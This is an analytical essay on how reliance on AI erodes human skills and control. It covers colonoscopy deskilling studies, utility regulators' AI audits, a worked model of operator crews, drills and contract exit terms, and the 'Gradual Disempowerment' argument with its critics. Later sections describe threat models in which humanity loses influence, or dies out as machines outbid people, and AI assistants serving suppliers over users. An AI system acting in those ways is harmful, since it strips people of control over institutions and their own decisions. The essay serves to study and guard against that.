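The best-known recent measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In this examination, doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so the same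 doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The season or another change at the centres could still explain part of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI,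 also cautioned against blaming AI alone. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, though they are so rare that a small drop would be hard to detect.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

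| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after giving AI up |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after giving AI up |

Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But their trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

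The Polish situation is closer to that of a control room where the staff rely on software until the night it fails. But in both studies the doctors still held the instrument and searched for themselves, while the software only pointed out places to look. Operators get much less practice when a machine does the whole job, and neither study shows how much skill they would lose.

### Dependence on suppliers

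A supplier can have as much control over a service as the software does. Suppose a water company would have to spend €900,000 on new software, testing and training to leave its supplier. Over a five-year contract, the supplier could charge up to €180,000 a year more than a rival before switching would save the company money. A legal right to leave may therefore not be enough, because the company may be unable to afford the switch.

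Organisations that share a supplier can also fail at the same time. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. An organisation that had planned to borrow equipment from its neighbours in an emergency could have found that their computers had crashed too.

New York's utility regulators warned in September 2026 of a "growing dependency" on AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The audit is at an early stage. On 17 September, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies. The commission will compare those policies with accepted standards for governing AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power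 Sector*. The utilities must report twice a year, and the commission will use the reports to judge what rules it needs (WXXI News, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*).

Most uses that utilities have described so far are modest, such as predicting power cuts, inspecting equipment and answering customers. A utility could probably operate for a week without any of them. But the Polish result suggests that people may lose skill even when software only advises them, so the commission has reason to look at advisory tools too.

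To learn how dependent a utility is, the commission would have to ask for more than a list of uses. It would have to ask what the utility would do on its first day without each system, how many employees could do the work, and when they last did it. It would also have to ask who supplies each system, because only a regulator can see that six utilities rely on the same company. Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October, covering human oversight and outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

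### A utility with twelve operators

An invented water utility hands its pumps and valves to software. On that day 12 employees can run the system by hand, and the utility needs 8 of them in an emergency. Each year 15% of them leave, and the utility trains nobody to replace them. After t years the number left is

N(t) = 12 × 0.85ᵗ

This gives 10.2 people after one year, 8.7 after two and 7.4 after three. The number drops below 8 after about two and a half years, even if the software works perfectly and nobody makes a bad decision.

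The utility can run into trouble well before then, because some people will be ill, on holiday or out of reach. The table assumes that each person has an 80% chance of being able to come in, independently of the others.

| People who can run the system by hand | Chance that at least 8 can come in |
|---|---|
| 14 | 99% |
| 12 | 93% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 8 | 17% |

Keeping only 8 people qualified is therefore far too few. If the board wants at least a 90% chance of a full crew, it has to keep 12 people qualified, which means training nine people every five years. The chance would be lower in a flood that blocked the roads and kept many of them at home at once.

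If training a new operator takes 18 months, the first trainees have to start within a year of the handover to be ready before the number of trained operators drops below eight. A utility that waits until the fourth year will have about six left to teach them.

**Drills** show whether the people on the list can still do the work. Suppose a practised crew takes over in 20 minutes, each month without practice adds 2 minutes, and customers lose water after 30. The longest safe gap between drills is then m months, where

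20 + 2m ≤ 30, so m ≤ 5

A drill every three months leaves some margin. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, compares this practice to pilots regularly flying without autopilot and argues that employers should require it rather than rely on good intentions. At the utility, the crew could start in a simulator and then run the real pumps for a shift on a quiet day, with the software ready to take over again. Some drills should be unannounced, and only people who have passed a drill in the past year should count towards the 12.

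**Exit terms** in the supplier's contract have to match what the crew can do. If the utility needs nine months to replace the supplier, and the crew can run the system by hand for six weeks before they are too tired to do it safely, the supplier must give at least seven and a half months' notice:

notice period + time the crew can manage by hand ≥ time to replace the supplier

The contract should also require the supplier to hand over the utility's settings and records in a format that a competing supplier can read. It should let the utility keep running the last version, and give it the files it needs to do so, because a bankrupt supplier may not honour a notice period.

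**An expiry date** makes the board check all this before the ability is gone. The software's authority ends on a set day unless the board renews it, and the board may renew it only after a successful drill. The same figures give the longest sensible term:

time until the crew is too small − time to train replacements = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 year

The Colorado River guidelines expired at a bad time, so the utility should set the software's authority to expire in a quiet season and have the replacement arrangement ready. If the crew fails the drill, the board can't safely switch the software off immediately. It should extend the authority for a few months, give the software no new tasks and train people in the meantime. A board can also renew the authority out of habit, so the manager whose budget benefits from the software shouldn't be the one who certifies the drill's result.

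If training costs €60,000 a person and drills cost €40,000 a year, the utility pays €148,000 a year to stay able to take control back. Software that saves €130,000 a year is then a bad purchase, though the board could mistake it for a good one if it left out this cost.

Some manual skills aren't worth keeping. No crew could dispatch a power grid by hand every five minutes, and buildings work well without lift operators. If the fallback is a simpler program, people need to know how to start, check and repair it. This takes fewer people than manual control would, but they still need practice.

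### From one utility to a whole society

A utility that has lost its operators can hire new ones as long as other utilities have kept theirs. If ten utilities each cut their crews and plan to borrow from their neighbours, the plan is reasonable for any one of them but fails when all ten need help.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over economies, governments and culture without any AI system seizing power, because people would hand over one task after another through choices that each seem reasonable.

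The argument starts from two reasons that institutions serve people: people control them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. A company needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so an economy that neglected people entirely would stop working. People easily overlook this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

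Suppose AI does more and more work better and more cheaply than people. A tax office automates its assessments, a company its purchasing and an army its patrols. Each step may be sensible, but each also removes people whose refusal used to matter. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring protests. AI could also help institutions that already gain from harming people, as tobacco companies did, to harm them more effectively.

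Using one institution to correct another can make the first harder to control. If people lose their wages to AI, for example, a government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because fixing the economic problem makes it both more important and harder to keep the government responsive.

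In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable but have little say over what happens. In the worst one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and humanity may die out. Either could happen without the AI systems disobeying anyone. The researchers concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

The early steps are easier to accept than the later ones because governments have often extended rights and schooling when they needed soldiers and skilled workers. The later steps are predictions that people would lose those rights once governments no longer needed their service or labor, and that they would then remain powerless permanently.

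### Why competition makes it hard to stop

Competition may stop people from acting on the danger even when they see it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that don't, and governments to face similar pressure from rival states.

A small difference in growth is enough. Suppose companies run by people and companies run by AI each have half of a market, and that the first group grows by 3% a year and the second by 8%. After t years, the share of the companies run by people is

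1 / (1 + (1.08/1.03)ᵗ)

That is 28% after 20 years and 9% after 50, even if no company run by people ever changes its mind. A rule requiring the same human review of every company would remove the disadvantage within one country, but companies abroad could still undercut those that follow it. The gap may not exist for some tasks, since a company whose AI makes expensive mistakes may grow more slowly.

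Expecting automation can have a similar effect. If employers believe AI will soon do a job, they stop training people for it, and then they need the AI. The hypothetical utility did much the same when it stopped training operators.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies this to governments that have AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. In its account, officials delegate more because human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside the software. People then lose the ability to make such decisions themselves, and eventually the ability to contest the software's decisions. The utility example supports the claim that people lose the ability to decide, but not that they end up unable to contest decisions, because regular training can interrupt the loss. It is less clear whether a government under pressure to save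 money would keep paying for that training.

### Ownership, votes and resistance

The most direct reply is that people would still own the machines and have votes. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in AI companies receives part of the companies' profits without working, and voters can tax the rest. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, so a government with another source of income won't necessarily ignore its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work and taxes.

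Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. To counter the reply about ownership, they cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners lost power to other people and many stayed rich, which weakens the comparison. The better objection is that ownership protects only owners, so someone with no shares who loses her job to software has only her vote left.

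AI could also give people more influence. A farmer could use an AI assistant to read a 900-page water plan, find the clause that cuts her ration and draft an objection before the deadline. If such help let people decide faster, they would lose less by staying in charge. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. However, a company that wants the farmer's water can spend more on the same kind of help, and the farmer needs to know that her assistant works for her and not for its supplier.

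A third reply is that labour's share of output in the United States stayed near 60% for more than a century, through electrification and computers, and that voting rights spread during the same period. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions will always need something that only people can provide. Past automation can't settle this, because no earlier machine could replace people so broadly.

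Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it. He thinks society wouldn't slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Following the historian Alex Roland, he says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

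This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They say much less about strikes, political parties or movements that might succeed. The New York and Connecticut inquiries are small examples of the corrective feedback Jedlička has in mind, although an inquiry doesn't take authority back from a machine. His own alternative isn't reassuring either, because he expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

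*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a test that both sides could accept. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to take control back. Delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. This is the same test as the utility's, applied to a civilisation, and a legal right that nobody could use isn't enough to pass it.

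### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of output that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and how complex laws become. Most of these figures measure how much people have delegated. To tell who is right, researchers also need to measure whether people can still get the outcomes they want after delegating.

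| What to measure | Expected if influence depends on being needed | Expected if ownership, votes and resistance are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' income from taxes on work, and how closely laws follow voters' wishes | Laws drift from voters' wishes after the income falls | Laws still follow voters' wishes |
| Households' income from wages, shares and public payments | Wages fall and nothing replaces them for long | Shares or public payments make up for lost wages |
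| Decisions that companies and agencies hand to AI | They rarely take one back, even after serious errors | They regularly take decisions back |
| Drills without AI | Failures become more common, and nobody pays to correct them | Failures lead to training, and later drills succeed |

A falling labour share would not be enough to prove Kulveit and colleagues right, because trade or weaker unions could also cause it, and it would be compatible with their critics' view as long as voters kept their influence. If labour's share stayed near 60% while AI spread, the process the paper describes would not have got far. The most informative comparison would be between similar countries or states that adopted AI at different times. This would still be difficult because researchers have to estimate voters' wishes from polls, and AI-written content may by then have changed what voters want.

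*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in individual users' real interactions with language models. Following a machine's advice is harmful when it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with judgements that aren't really her own, but deference does no harm in itself, so the paper separates it from disempowerment. The paper connects this to the larger scenario through competition, since teams of people and AI could outperform people working alone while producing results that reflect human values less well.

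A permit office could check for that drift. Each year it could give the same 200 past applications to two groups of officials, one working with AI and one without, and compare what they refused and why. If the groups differed, a panel could say which decisions it would defend in public, without knowing which group had made them. The officials working without AI would also get some practice.

Regulators could start collecting evidence now. New York's commission could ask utilities to state in each report how often they switched off an AI system (whether in a drill or for real), how long it took people to take over, and which services customers lost in the meantime.
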